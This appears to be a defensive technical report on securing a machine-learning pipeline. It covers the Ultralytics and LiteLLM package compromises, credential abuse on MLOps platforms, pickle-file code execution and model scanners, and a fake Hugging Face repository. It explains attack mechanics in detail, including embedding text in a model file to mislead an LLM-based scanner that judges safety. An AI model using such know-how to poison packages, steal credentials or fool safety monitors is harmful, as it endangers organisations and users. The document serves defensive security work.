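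Attestations did not prevent either pair of releases. Those for the first pair were accurate, but they described a build that used a poisoned cache. The second pair had no attestations, but installation tools didn't check for them. PyPI expects such attacks to become less effective once tools record where a package normally comes from and detect when its attestations are missing. Such a check would have blocked the second pair (8.3.45 and 8.3.46) but accepted the first (8.3.41 and 8.3.42).

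*PyPI on Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* (Gooding, 2024) finds no basis for the maintainers' claim that the attacker had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. The records support that conclusion, and nobody forged an attestation. Like the signature on the marketplace's poisoned model, an attestation shows where a file came from but doesn't guarantee that it is harmless.

### LiteLLM in 2026

The closest counterpart in 2026 is LiteLLM, a package that routes requests to many providers' language models. Attackers compromised it in March and again in October, and its maintainers published detailed accounts. Far less is known about the April compromise of PyTorch Lightning, a package for training models. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* infers from upload records that someone with valid credentials bypassed the normal release process. For example, the malicious versions came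 from a different version of Python, and two sister packages that are normally released within seconds of Lightning had no new release. Lightning AI had not disclosed the root cause.

Akamai (2026) traces the March attack on LiteLLM to a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow in Trivy, a vulnerability scanner. PyPI had warned about this kind of weakness after the Ultralytics compromise. The attackers used a token stolen from the Trivy project to distribute a version of the scanner that collected credentials. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build workflow without pinning the version, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026), so the scanner could copy the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

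These versions also stole credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive from the attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

LiteLLM then strengthened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists Trusted Publishing, signed container images (packaged programs ready to run on a server), a private repository for releases, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. Several of these measures would have helped against the March attack.

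The October attack got past them all. LiteLLM at first suspected that engineers' tokens had leaked through its log files. Its later root-cause analysis, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises, found a different cause. On 27 May, someone committed a file to a public repository that contained the master key to an experimental internal platform. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the platform and found a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner and worked on every repository.

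With the owner's access, the attacker ran workflows that stole similar tokens from two engineers. LiteLLM had relaxed the laptop rule that week so that two engineers could deliver daily bug fixes to customers. The change let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker turned off the protection on the release code and changed the workflow to take its source from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a copy whose name differs from the real `BerriAI/litellm` by one hyphen. On 21 October, they started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. They used a third account to delete the workflow's records.

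LiteLLM (2026) reports that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. It was on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes and had roughly 49,000 downloads. The attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours.

The earlier Ultralytics attacker started with no rights to the project and needed an old token for the second pair of releases. The LiteLLM attacker had an owner's rights and didn't need a PyPI token, because the pipeline requested a fresh credential automatically. Short-lived credentials protect against someone who steals a copy and uses it later, but they offer little protection against someone who controls the workflow that receives them. Approval by two people also fails if one person holds both people's tokens. The laptop rule was the better control because it required something an attacker couldn't copy over the internet.

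The build record was again accurate. Help Net Security reports that the record for LiteLLM's container image listed the lookalike repository as the source. In 2024, missing records revealed that the second pair of Ultralytics releases was compromised, but in this case an installer had to compare the repository name in the record with the expected one to detect the problem. A program can do that easily and is much better than a person at noticing a difference as small as a hyphen.

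### Pinning, hashes and waiting

The marketplace can control which package versions it installs, even though it can't repair other people's release processes. Pinning means naming an exact version instead of accepting the latest. A lock file pins every package, including those that other packages require, and records a hash of each one. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents. If the contents change, the hash no longer matches and the installer refuses the file. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) points out that the common command `pip freeze` lists only names and versions, so its output is not a lock file in this sense.

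PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious March versions of LiteLLM in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs were unpinned and fetched the newest version. LiteLLM gives a shorter duration of about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) links to an analysis in which Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. His figures imply a share of about 60%, so about half of installs were unpinned on either count.

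Hnyk also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. A company could therefore install LiteLLM through another package without choosing it. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected in March because it pinned its dependencies, according to LiteLLM's statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026).

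If the marketplace's build service installed the latest version of every package once a day at a random time, its chance of getting the malicious release would have been about 7% in October 2026, 11% in March (using PyPI's duration) and 52% for the first Ultralytics release. A service that builds every hour would have installed all three.

The malicious code in these PyPI attacks had new version numbers, so pinning the version would have been enough, even without a hash. Hashes matter where a name can point to different contents over time. In October, the container labels `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to the malicious LiteLLM image for more than two hours. Labels on workflow components can also move, so PyPI recommends identifying these components by a hash of their contents. The marketplace should identify its scanners by hash too, since a scanner in the build workflow can often read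 the same secrets as the build.

Pinning doesn't help a company that updates its lock file while a malicious version is available, because the file will then record that version's hash. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore package versions less than, say, three days old. Among the exposures with a known end, the longest lasted about 12 hours, so a three-day cooldown would have avoided all of them.

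A cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI suggests pairing it with a vulnerability scanner, and some update tools skip the cooldown for security updates. Skipping it can be risky, because anyone who rushed to install Ultralytics 8.3.42 as the fix for 8.3.41 got the same malware. Someone should check a fix before overriding the cooldown, especially if the maintainers haven't yet explained how the attack happened.

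### What a stolen login can do on a training platform

An attacker with a valid login doesn't need a malicious package. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson show how the thefts from Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI mentioned earlier would work. These platforms keep datasets, training jobs and models in one place, so one login may give access to several pipeline stages.

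| Platform | How the attacker gets the credential in the example | What they take |
|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning | Tricks a data scientist into approving a login that the attacker started | Models |
| BigML | Finds an API key in public source code | Private datasets |
| Vertex AI | Takes over an engineer's computer and copies the access tokens | Every model the engineer can access |

The attacks use the platforms' normal functions, so no software update will prevent them. On Vertex AI, for example, the attacker exports a model to cloud storage and downloads it, as an engineer would. Hawkins and Thompson also cover data poisoning through the same access. They released a tool, MLOKit, that automates parts of the attacks so defenders can test their own systems.

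Each example has a different best control. Secret scanning, which searches code for passwords and keys, would find the BigML key. Expiry would limit the damage if scanning missed it, but BigML's keys never expire, so the company has to replace them itself. Two-factor login is good general protection but may fail in the Azure example, because the data scientist completes the login for the attacker. In the Vertex AI example, the damage depends mostly on how much the engineer's account can access.

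Hawkins later gave the minimum permissions for similar attacks on Amazon's platform, SageMaker:

| Action | Access to SageMaker | Access to file storage |
|---|---|---|
| Find and download a model | Read only | Read only |
| Replace a model's file | Read only | Read and write |
| Run a script when a notebook starts | Full | None listed |

In the second row, an attacker with only read access to the platform that lists a model can still replace the model. The registry entry points to a file in storage, and anyone who can write to the storage can change the file without touching the entry. An analyst who checked only the registry's permissions would miss this path. In the marketplace's attack graph, a fact such as `grantsWrite(devCredential, registry)` should also cover write access to the storage behind the registry.

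Read access is enough to steal a model, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets. Setting permissions per project limits the loss. A data scientist who works on the scam classifier needs access to that model and its dataset, but not to another team's models and datasets.

The jobs need narrow permissions too. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran its own code in a Vertex AI training job and found that the code could obtain the credentials of the job's service identity, which had extensive permissions. In such a case, restricting the data scientist's account achieves little, because anyone using the account can start a job that has more permissions than the account does.

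Write access to source code can have the same effect. In one of Hawkins's examples, the attacker finds a token for the code repository on a shared drive and uses it to edit a training project. The automated training system then fetches the change and runs it. Requiring a second person to approve changes to training code would stop this, unless the attacker can approve the change with another stolen account.

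### Which logs reveal the theft

Hawkins matches combinations of ordinary events. On SageMaker, his query looks for one account at one network address that, within 24 hours, lists the models, reads the details of one, checks the storage settings and downloads a file. A similar query for replaced models also requires an upload. On Azure, he combines records of who read the model and storage entries with logs of file downloads and uploads.

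These logs must be turned on before a theft, because missing records can't be recovered afterward. Google's platform requires Data Access audit logs to be enabled, and MLflow, an open-source registry, records the relevant requests only if it is started with extra options. LiteLLM's attacker also deleted workflow logs, so the marketplace should copy its logs to a system that its developers and repository owners can't alter.

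Hawkins shows that the SageMaker and Azure queries find his own attacks but doesn't report how many false alarms they produce. Data scientists list, inspect and download models as part of their job, so there could be many false alarms. One of his MLflow queries looks for the name "mlokit" in the log, so it catches only attackers who use that tool and don't hide its name.

The marketplace should raise an alert whenever any account other than the API server or the build service fetches the approved model. An alert on bulk downloads would suit a company with hundreds of models, but the marketplace has only one that matters, and a thief needs to download it only once. For the private messages, the amount of data downloaded is a better signal, because people who investigate complaints read a few conversations at a time, while a thief would want millions. Either alert may arrive after the download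 has finished, so the marketplace still needs narrow permissions.

### What an automated assessment can check

Much of this advice concerns settings that a program can read. PyPI recommends Zizmor, a free tool that finds insecure patterns in GitHub workflows, including the risky trigger and shared caches. The table shows how much such checks could help against the main steps of these attacks.

| Step | Control | What a program can verify |
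|---|---|---|
| A pull request runs a stranger's commands (Ultralytics) | Separate builds without secrets | The trigger and permissions, from the workflow file |
| A release uses a poisoned cache (Ultralytics) | Clean release builds | Whether builds share a cache, from the workflow file |
| An old token publishes new versions (Ultralytics) | Short-lived credentials; revoking old tokens | That the workflow refers to a token, but not whether PyPI still accepts it |
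| A build runs a tampered scanner (LiteLLM, March) | Pinning with hashes | Whether every component has a hash, from the workflow and lock files |
| A master key remains valid after a leak (LiteLLM, October) | Secret scanning, then revocation | The leak, but not the revocation |
| One attacker approves a release as two engineers (LiteLLM, October) | Approval tied to a device | The approval rule, but not who is using the accounts |
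| A release takes its source from a lookalike (LiteLLM, October) | Comparison with the expected source | The repository name, from the build record |
| A stolen login downloads a model or dataset (IBM) | Permissions for each project; alerts | Permissions and log settings, but not whether anyone responds to an alert |

Automated checks are weakest for credentials. Ultralytics lists secret scanning of its code among its security measures, but scanning code will not find an old token stored correctly in the build service's settings. To find such tokens, the assessor needs a list of every active credential with its owner, permissions and date of last use. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI noted that a token is a good candidate for revocation if nobody has used it for a while and the project keeps publishing by other means.

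In May, LiteLLM's team found a leaked key but failed to revoke it. Assessors who count secret scanning as a control should therefore ask for evidence that the last few leaked keys no longer work, and the most reliable test is to try them.

An assessment of LiteLLM's release rules at the start of October would have found the laptop requirement in place, but that finding would have been out of date by the 21st. The program should read the live settings every day and report any change to a person, even when the change has a good business reason.

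Two more rules can connect this stage to the marketplace's attack graph. K stands for a package and J for a job, and the other letters keep their earlier meanings.

```
controlsJob(P, J) :- canPublish(P, K), installsLatest(J, K).
holds(P, C)       :- controlsJob(P, J), availableTo(C, J).
```

If an attacker can publish a version of a package, and a job installs the latest version, the attacker controls the job and gets every credential available to it. The earlier graph assumed that the attacker held `devCredential`, but these rules can derive that fact. A program can fill in `installsLatest` from the lock file, and `availableTo` from the pipeline definition and cloud configuration.

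The company cannot find out who can publish each package, because that depends on the security of strangers such as Trivy's maintainers. It is safer to assume that an attacker can publish any of them. The graph will then show a path for every unpinned package in a job that has a useful credential. The company can remove the path by pinning the package or taking the credential away from the job.

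## The registry: scanning model files before they are loaded

The marketplace's pipeline starts with a text classifier that a stranger uploaded to a public hub. Pinning the classifier with a hash ensures that the company always gets the same file, but doesn't help if that file was malicious from the start. In some formats, loading a model runs any code its publisher put in the file. The private registry is a good place to stop malicious files, provided that data scientists also get their models from it and never directly from the hub.

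### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter that comes with Python. *DITTO* (Qin, Li et al., 2026) explains that most of these instructions do routine work, such as gathering numbers into a list. The dangerous ones import a function from an installed Python module, call it, or alter an existing object.

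Python has these instructions so that it can save almost any object, however complicated. The author of a class can specify which function should rebuild its objects, and Python writes that function's name and arguments into the file. Loading then goes like this:

1. The interpreter reads the function's name and imports the function.
2. It reads the arguments from the file.
3. It calls the function and puts the result into the model.

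The interpreter doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with the model. A publisher can name one that runs operating-system commands, and these run with the permissions of whoever loads the file. They can finish before the data scientist has seen anything of the model. One more rule adds this route to the marketplace's attack graph, with F for a file:

```
controlsJob(P, J) :- canUpload(P, F), loadsPickle(J, F).
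```

Anyone can upload to the public hub, so a job that loads pickle files from there gives the publisher every credential available to it.

Safetensors avoids the problem by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file contains only a header and the blocks of numbers it describes, so the loader only has to copy the numbers into memory. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that independent security audits have examined the format. But the file doesn't contain the program that does the calculations, so the user has to get that from somewhere else, and a configuration file or an unsafe loader can still run a stranger's code. The numbers can also contain a backdoor, which no file format prevents.

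### How common pickle still is

Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories. Their count included old repositories and the later one did not, so the difference suggests that most new publishers have switched from pickle, not that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) reports that over 700,000 Hugging Face models use safetensors.

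Many repositories contain the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats, because publishers keep the pickle version for older software. People who fine-tune a model sometimes add a pickle file with their training settings, even when the original publisher used safetensors. The marketplace should therefore download only the file it needs instead of the whole repository.

A file's extension doesn't reliably show whether it is a pickle. Qin and colleagues checked 1,266 files that had typical pickle extensions but no scan result from Hugging Face, and 580 of them didn't need pickle. An inventory program that fills in `loadsPickle` from extensions will produce many false entries, so it should check the files' contents.

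### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

The simplest scanners read a pickle file without running it and check the functions it names against a list. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions, Fickling has a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

Qin and colleagues ran all three on 706 harmless files. PickleScan flagged 177 of them, about 25%. That share is slightly inflated because the researchers chose 21 of the files for their "unsafe" label on Hugging Face. Without those, it is 22.8%. Fickling flagged nearly every file it could read, because its default list permits a few of Python's own functions and almost nothing from machine learning libraries.

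Many false alarms come from `getattr`, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. YOLO image-recognition models use it to rebuild their objects when loaded, but attackers can use it too. Any list of allowed or forbidden functions will therefore either block harmless models or leave `getattr` available to attackers.

Lists also miss attacks. An attacker can choose a harmful function that the list's maintainers didn't think of, or package the file so that the scanner can't open it but the machine learning software can. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested 25 published variants of these two tricks. ModelScan caught 9, PickleScan 14, Fickling 18, and the newer ModelAudit 19.

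Sometimes a scanner returns no result. ModelScan failed to analyze about a fifth of the 1,051 files in Qin and colleagues' benchmark. A registry that treats a missing result as a pass would admit all of these files, and an attacker would only need to make a file that crashes the scanner.

### Restricting what a file may call

A restricted loader replaces the part of Python that reads pickle files and blocks calls to any function outside a permitted set, so it works without having to detect whether a file is malicious.

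PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning framework, has such a loader, called weights-only, which has been on by default since version 2.6. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* (2026) describes its adoption as low because of worries about compatibility. The worries have some basis, since the loader would have refused at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined. Some libraries turn the loader off so that their own models will load.

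PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, has a separate set of permitted classes and functions for each library. A program builds the set by reading the library's source code, starting with the class of the expected model, and finding the other classes and functions needed to rebuild it, which takes about 14 seconds per library. If a file names a function outside the set, PickleBall substitutes a dummy and stops only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load when the missing part is, for example, a leftover training record.

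Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. It blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 51 of the harmless ones (20%). The weights-only loader also blocked all 84 but refused 95 harmless models (38%).

Refusal rates varied widely between libraries. Two YOLO libraries account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 refusals. For the other 14 libraries, it refused only 7 of 189 models, or 4%. PyTorch's weights-only loader refused every model from four libraries (the two YOLO ones, one for speech and one for labelling text) and accepted every model from the remaining 12. A company can therefore find out in an afternoon whether restricted loading will work for it. If the marketplace's classifier comes from one of the 12, the weights-only loader is enough without PickleBall.

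Restricted loading has two weaknesses. An attacker might combine permitted functions to cause harm, although Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on these loaders. PickleBall also depends on a good analysis of the library, and the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before their program could read it properly.

### Judging how a function is used

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, addresses the `getattr` problem by looking at what a file does with a function after importing it. It works in three steps:

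1. **Tracing.** DITTO has the machine learning framework open the file as usual, so it finds the same pickle instructions that a user's computer would. It then takes over from Python's interpreter and follows the instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones. Where the file would call a function, DITTO writes down the function and its arguments.
2. **Extraction.** It discards routine steps and keeps those that involve a function outside PyTorch's permitted set. This shortens the record by nearly 90% on average.
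3. **Judgement.** A language model reads what is left and decides whether it looks like the rebuilding of a model or like an attack.

The record for a YOLO model shows `getattr` fetching a method of the detection module and no file or network access, so the language model classifies it as harmless.

The benchmark has 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones. DITTO detected all 92 malicious files and flagged an average of 7 harmless files over three runs, a false-positive rate of 0.7%. It took about 4 seconds per file, compared with 0.2 seconds for the scanners that use lists.

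The result depends heavily on which language model does the judging. The figures above are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose verdict contradicted its own reasoning in 7 of its 20 false alarms. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The missed files were demonstrations that did things like printing a message, so GPT-4.1-nano may have applied a narrower definition of malicious. Even so, a company that changes its language model to save money should repeat the test.

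Zero misses in 92 files is also weaker evidence than it seems. The true miss rate could easily be 3% even if the files were a random sample of attacks, and they aren't. Most come from a collection Kellas and colleagues assembled, and Qin and colleagues created nine themselves to demonstrate weaknesses in other scanners. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. The researchers tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but one attempt is little evidence of what a persistent attacker could do.

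DITTO's most useful output may be the shortened record, which shows where an imported function came from and what the file did with it. A reviewer who gets only a "dangerous import" warning has to take the file apart to find this out.

### Running the model under observation

A defender can also load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, records system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things like open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Ordinary loading produces thousands of these calls, so ModelShield tags each one with the model operation that caused it and follows the tags into any new processes. It then compares the sequence of calls with 195 attack patterns. One pattern is reading a private key, connecting to an outside address and sending a similar amount of data there. ModelShield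 also generates a suitable input and runs the model on it, because some attacks start only when the model is used.

On the collection from Kellas and colleagues, ModelShield raised no alarm on any of the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones:

| Reason for the miss | Files |
|---|---|
| The file ran but did nothing that matched a pattern; 16 of these only printed a message | 23 |
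| The attack needed Python packages that the test machine lacked | 5 |
| The attack was for Windows, and the test machine ran Linux | 4 |
| The code crashed or referred to a missing file | 4 |
| The file was harmless and had the wrong label | 1 |

Ali and Case say that none of these is a failure of classification, since ModelShield flagged every malicious pattern it observed. That is true, but the nine files missed because of the test machine would be real attacks on a user with the right packages or operating system. Five of the nine were missed because packages were missing, and ModelShield caught them once Ali and Case installed those packages. The files that print messages do no damage, but a registry should still refuse them because a model has no good reason to contain such code.

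Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*. Their tool, RE-MOAT, uses a list of the actions a framework normally performs while loading or running a model and flags everything else. The list has only 27 distinct entries for three frameworks, because models made with the same framework behave much alike. A model that contacts a server while loading from a local disk is suspicious whatever the model is for.

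Digregorio and colleagues loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. RE-MOAT flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. This is the best evidence in these tests that a scanner can have very few false alarms. With no false alarms in about 78,000 files, the true rate is probably below 0.004%, whereas ModelShield's clean result on 252 files is compatible with a rate of about 1%. But Digregorio and colleagues left out 12% of the files they had collected, because those needed additional packages, and they loaded the models without running them.

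Better patterns won't remove all the limits of observation. An attack may wait for a particular input or a later date, and neither tool would detect it in a short test. Digregorio and colleagues also took no measures against files that detect when they are being observed, though they know of no models that do this.

### Different scores on the same files

Each tool did best in tests run by the people who built it. The results may still be right, and they can be checked against each other because three of the teams used nearly the same collection of files. The table lists false alarms out of about 252 harmless files, then misses out of about 84 malicious ones. Digregorio and colleagues used 254 harmless and 80 malicious files.

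| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | Ali and Case | Digregorio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 / 9 | 16 / 9 | 16 / 7 |
| PickleScan | – | 16 / 5 | – |
| Fickling | – | 252 / 82 | 96 / 0 |
| Weights-only loader | 95 / 0 | – | 96 / 0 |
| PickleBall | 51 / 0 | 51 / 0 | 52 / 0 |
| ModelShield | – | 0 / 37 | – |
| RE-MOAT | – | – | 0 / 21 |

The figures for ModelScan and the restricted loaders agree well, but those for Fickling differ widely. Digregorio and colleagues describe a mode of Fickling that checks files while they load, whereas Ali and Case used a later version that failed to read PyTorch's archives. It is hard to see how a failure to read files could count as an alarm for every harmless file and a miss for almost every malicious one, so Ali and Case's row for Fickling is best ignored.

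PickleScan's results also conflict. The benchmark for DITTO includes almost all of these files, and the totals Qin and colleagues report imply roughly 95 false alarms on the harmless ones, against 16 in the test by Ali and Case. The most likely explanation is that Qin and colleagues counted PickleScan's milder warnings as alarms and Ali and Case did not. A registry also has to decide whether to treat milder warnings as alarms. Of the files in Qin and colleagues' survey that had a result from Hugging Face's pickle scan, 34% were labelled "caution", so blocking at that level would create a lot of work.

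The results also depend on how the test files are labelled. RE-MOAT's 21 misses are files that mostly just print a message. Digregorio and colleagues consider these files harmless, and with their own labels RE-MOAT has no misses. Their labels also raise ModelScan's false alarms from 16 to 35, because ModelScan flags code that is present in the files. A company should first decide whether to keep out only files that do harm or any file that runs code. The second rule is better for a registry because it's easier to check and excludes little that anyone needs.

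### What turned up among 145,000 models

Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded to three public hubs in the spring of 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Of those 41, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%.

These percentages can't be used to rank ModelShield against the others. The 41 models are the ones ModelShield found, so it scores 100% by definition, and any it missed are left out. The comparison is also unfair to ModelScan, because ten of the models have names that refer to bypassing it.

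For a fairer check, Ali and Case ran all the list-based scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected every model that any scanner flagged. Of the 565 flagged models, 8 were malicious, and ModelShield had caught 5 of those 8. Of the three it missed, two crashed before their code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. Eight malicious models are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the result shows that 41 is an undercount.

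Most of the 41 were probably not attacks on anyone. At least 35 have names that indicate a scanner bypass, a security test or a proof of concept, and most had never been downloaded. Ali and Case classify two as real malware. One gave its publisher remote control of the computer that loaded it. After three days online it had 108 downloads, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. The repository was described as containing a language model that needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, so a size check would have caught it without any code analysis.

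### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are so rare that even a very accurate scanner will mostly flag harmless ones. If p is the share of models that are malicious, r the share of those that the scanner detects, and f its false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a hub scans the 145,000 models with a scanner that detects all 41 malicious ones and has DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7%. The scanner would also flag about 1,015 of the other 144,959 models, so only 41 of its 1,056 alarms, or about 4%, would be real.

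This calculation assumes that there were only 41 malicious models, that the scanner would catch all of them, and that a false-positive rate from a benchmark of pickle files applies to everything people upload. The first assumption is false and the others are doubtful, so it's worth checking how much they affect the result.

| Assumption | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
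| As above | 41 | 1,015 | 4% |
| Malicious models are as common as in the check of 10,000 (8 found) | 116 | 1,014 | 10% |
| Only the two cases of real malware count | 2 | 1,054 | 0.2% |
| Only 9.3% of the models contain pickle, and the hub scans only those | 41 | 94 | 30% |
| The scanner has ModelScan's error rates from the test by Kellas and colleagues | 37 | 9,200 | 0.4% |

The rate of malicious models seems fairly stable. Digregorio and colleagues found 23 in 77,974 files (0.029%), almost the same rate as the 41 in 145,000 (0.028%) found with a tool that works differently. Ali and Case later scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 malicious ones (0.047%).

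Benchmarks probably overstate the false-positive rate for ordinary uploads. In the check of 10,000 models, all the list-based scanners together flagged fewer than 6% of the harmless ones, while ModelAudit alone flagged 36% of the harmless files in the collection from Kellas and colleagues. The fourth row of the table suggests one reason, which is that these scanners find little to flag in safetensors files, so false alarms become rarer as more publishers use the format.

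A private registry can tolerate false positives much more easily than a hub. If the marketplace imports 20 pickle models a year, a false-positive rate of 0.7% means one false alarm in about seven years, and PickleScan's 25% means five a year. The company has time to investigate each one, but it usually doesn't need to, because it can reject the file and use another model. A hub can't reject files as freely, because removing a harmless model is unfair to its publisher.

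Few alarms are real, and a reviewer who has seen only false ones will be inclined to approve the next flagged file, especially if a colleague is waiting for the model. The rule should therefore reject flagged files by default and require a written reason for any exception.

### An admission rule

No single scanning method is enough to justify admitting a pickle file. Scanners that read files miss unfamiliar tricks, and tools that run the files miss attacks that don't start during the test. Ali and Case recommend using both kinds together, which makes sense because they fail for different reasons. But the format rule should come first, because it takes almost no effort and removes most of the problem.

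| Step | What the registry requires | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A safetensors file whose contents match its extension and whose size fits the model it claims to be | The requester looks for a safetensors version; if none exists, the file goes on as an exception |
| Scan | A completed scan with no warning | A warning, a crash or a missing result sends the file to review |
| Isolated test load | No unexpected file access, new process or network connection while the model loads and runs | The registry rejects the file |
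| Human review | Approval by someone other than the requester, with a written reason for any exception | The registry rejects the file |

Software can do the first three steps. The test machine should have the same operating system and packages as the marketplace's servers, because ModelShield missed nine files when it lacked these. It should run the model on made-up inputs and on some real messages with the private details removed. It should have no credentials and no route to other machines, and the company should wipe it after each test.

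If the model loads under PyTorch's weights-only setting, the test job should use that setting. The job should also convert each admitted pickle model to safetensors, and the registry should store only the converted version. The conversion has to happen on the isolated machine because it requires loading the original file. Some models won't convert, particularly those that depend on custom classes. The marketplace could run such a model on a separate server with few permissions, but it can almost certainly find another text classifier that does convert.

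The reviewer should get a record of what the file does, like the one DITTO produces, and the log of the test load. If a safetensors file has a clean scan and the test load showed nothing unusual, the reviewer only needs to check the publisher and file size quickly. The registry then records the approved file's hash and the names of the requester and reviewer.

The same format rule should apply to the company's own models. If the build service saves the fine-tuned classifier as safetensors and the API server refuses to load anything else, an intruder who replaces the file in storage can change the classifier's answers but can't use the file to run code on the server. A hub's "safe" label can't replace these controls. Hugging Face's scanners had fully flagged only six of the 41 malicious models when ModelShield found them, and all 21 of the "unsafe" files that Qin and colleagues inspected were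 harmless.

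## The registry: false names, unsafe loaders and signatures

A model on a public hub is usually a folder of files called a repository. Besides the weights (the numbers the model learned), it can contain a configuration file, a description called a model card, and Python scripts. The scanners described so far examine the weights file. In three cases from 2026, the danger was mostly in the other files or in the software that read them, so a clean scan of the weights would not have shown that the model was safe to use.

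### The false privacy filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that finds and removes personal details in text. The marketplace might well use it to remove names and phone numbers from messages before contractors label them. The real model is at `openai/privacy-filter`. On 7 May, a different repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, was among the top trending models on Hugging Face.

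HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the imitation copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. It differed in its instructions, which told users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

The script `loader.py` began with a dummy model and fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary loader. It then called a function that was named as if it verified a checksum but that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command started a series of downloads that ended with a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without a message.

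A scanner that reads only model files would have ignored `loader.py`. Even a reviewer who read the script would have seen the code that fetches a command but not the command itself, which the attacker kept elsewhere and could change without touching the repository. HiddenLayer also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script two weeks earlier, under names such as `DeepSeek-V4-Pro`.

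A test on an isolated machine would have revealed the attack if the tester followed the instructions and recorded network connections, but not if the tester only loaded the weights. The final program looks for signs of a virtual machine, which many testers use, but the script contacts the text-sharing site before that check, even on Linux.

### Why 244,000 downloads meant little

The false repository received 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads in less than 18 hours, or at least 13,500 downloads an hour. The most popular pickle file in the survey by Qin and colleagues averaged about 10,000 an hour. A repository from an unknown account is unlikely to have overtaken that file within a day.

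HiddenLayer considers the download and like counts almost certainly inflated. Its best evidence is the names of the 667 accounts that left likes. Of these names, 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer gives no such breakdown for the downloads, so the number of real ones is unknown.

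TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* mistakes downloads for computers when it reports that criminals distributed malware to more than 240,000 computers. One program can download the same repository thousands of times, and the malware infected only Windows computers whose users ran the script.

Other attackers have faked popularity on a larger scale. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found thousands of pages that advertised fake game cheats. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the accounts behind them gave one another about 340,000 stars (GitHub's version of likes), or roughly 200 per repository. Fake likes can also attract real users by moving a repository up the trending list.

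The marketplace should therefore ignore downloads and likes when it admits a model, and instead use a list of approved publishers. Someone should copy each publisher's exact account name from the publisher's own website, since a search on the hub may lead to an imitator's account. The import program can then accept `openai` and refuse `Open-OSS`. The list will also exclude many honest small publishers, whose models would need human review.

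### Checking one thing and loading another

Some models need custom Python code from their repository. Hugging Face's libraries have a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that allows this code to run. It is off by default, and the loader should then stop with an error if a model requires custom code. In 2026, researchers published several ways around this protection.

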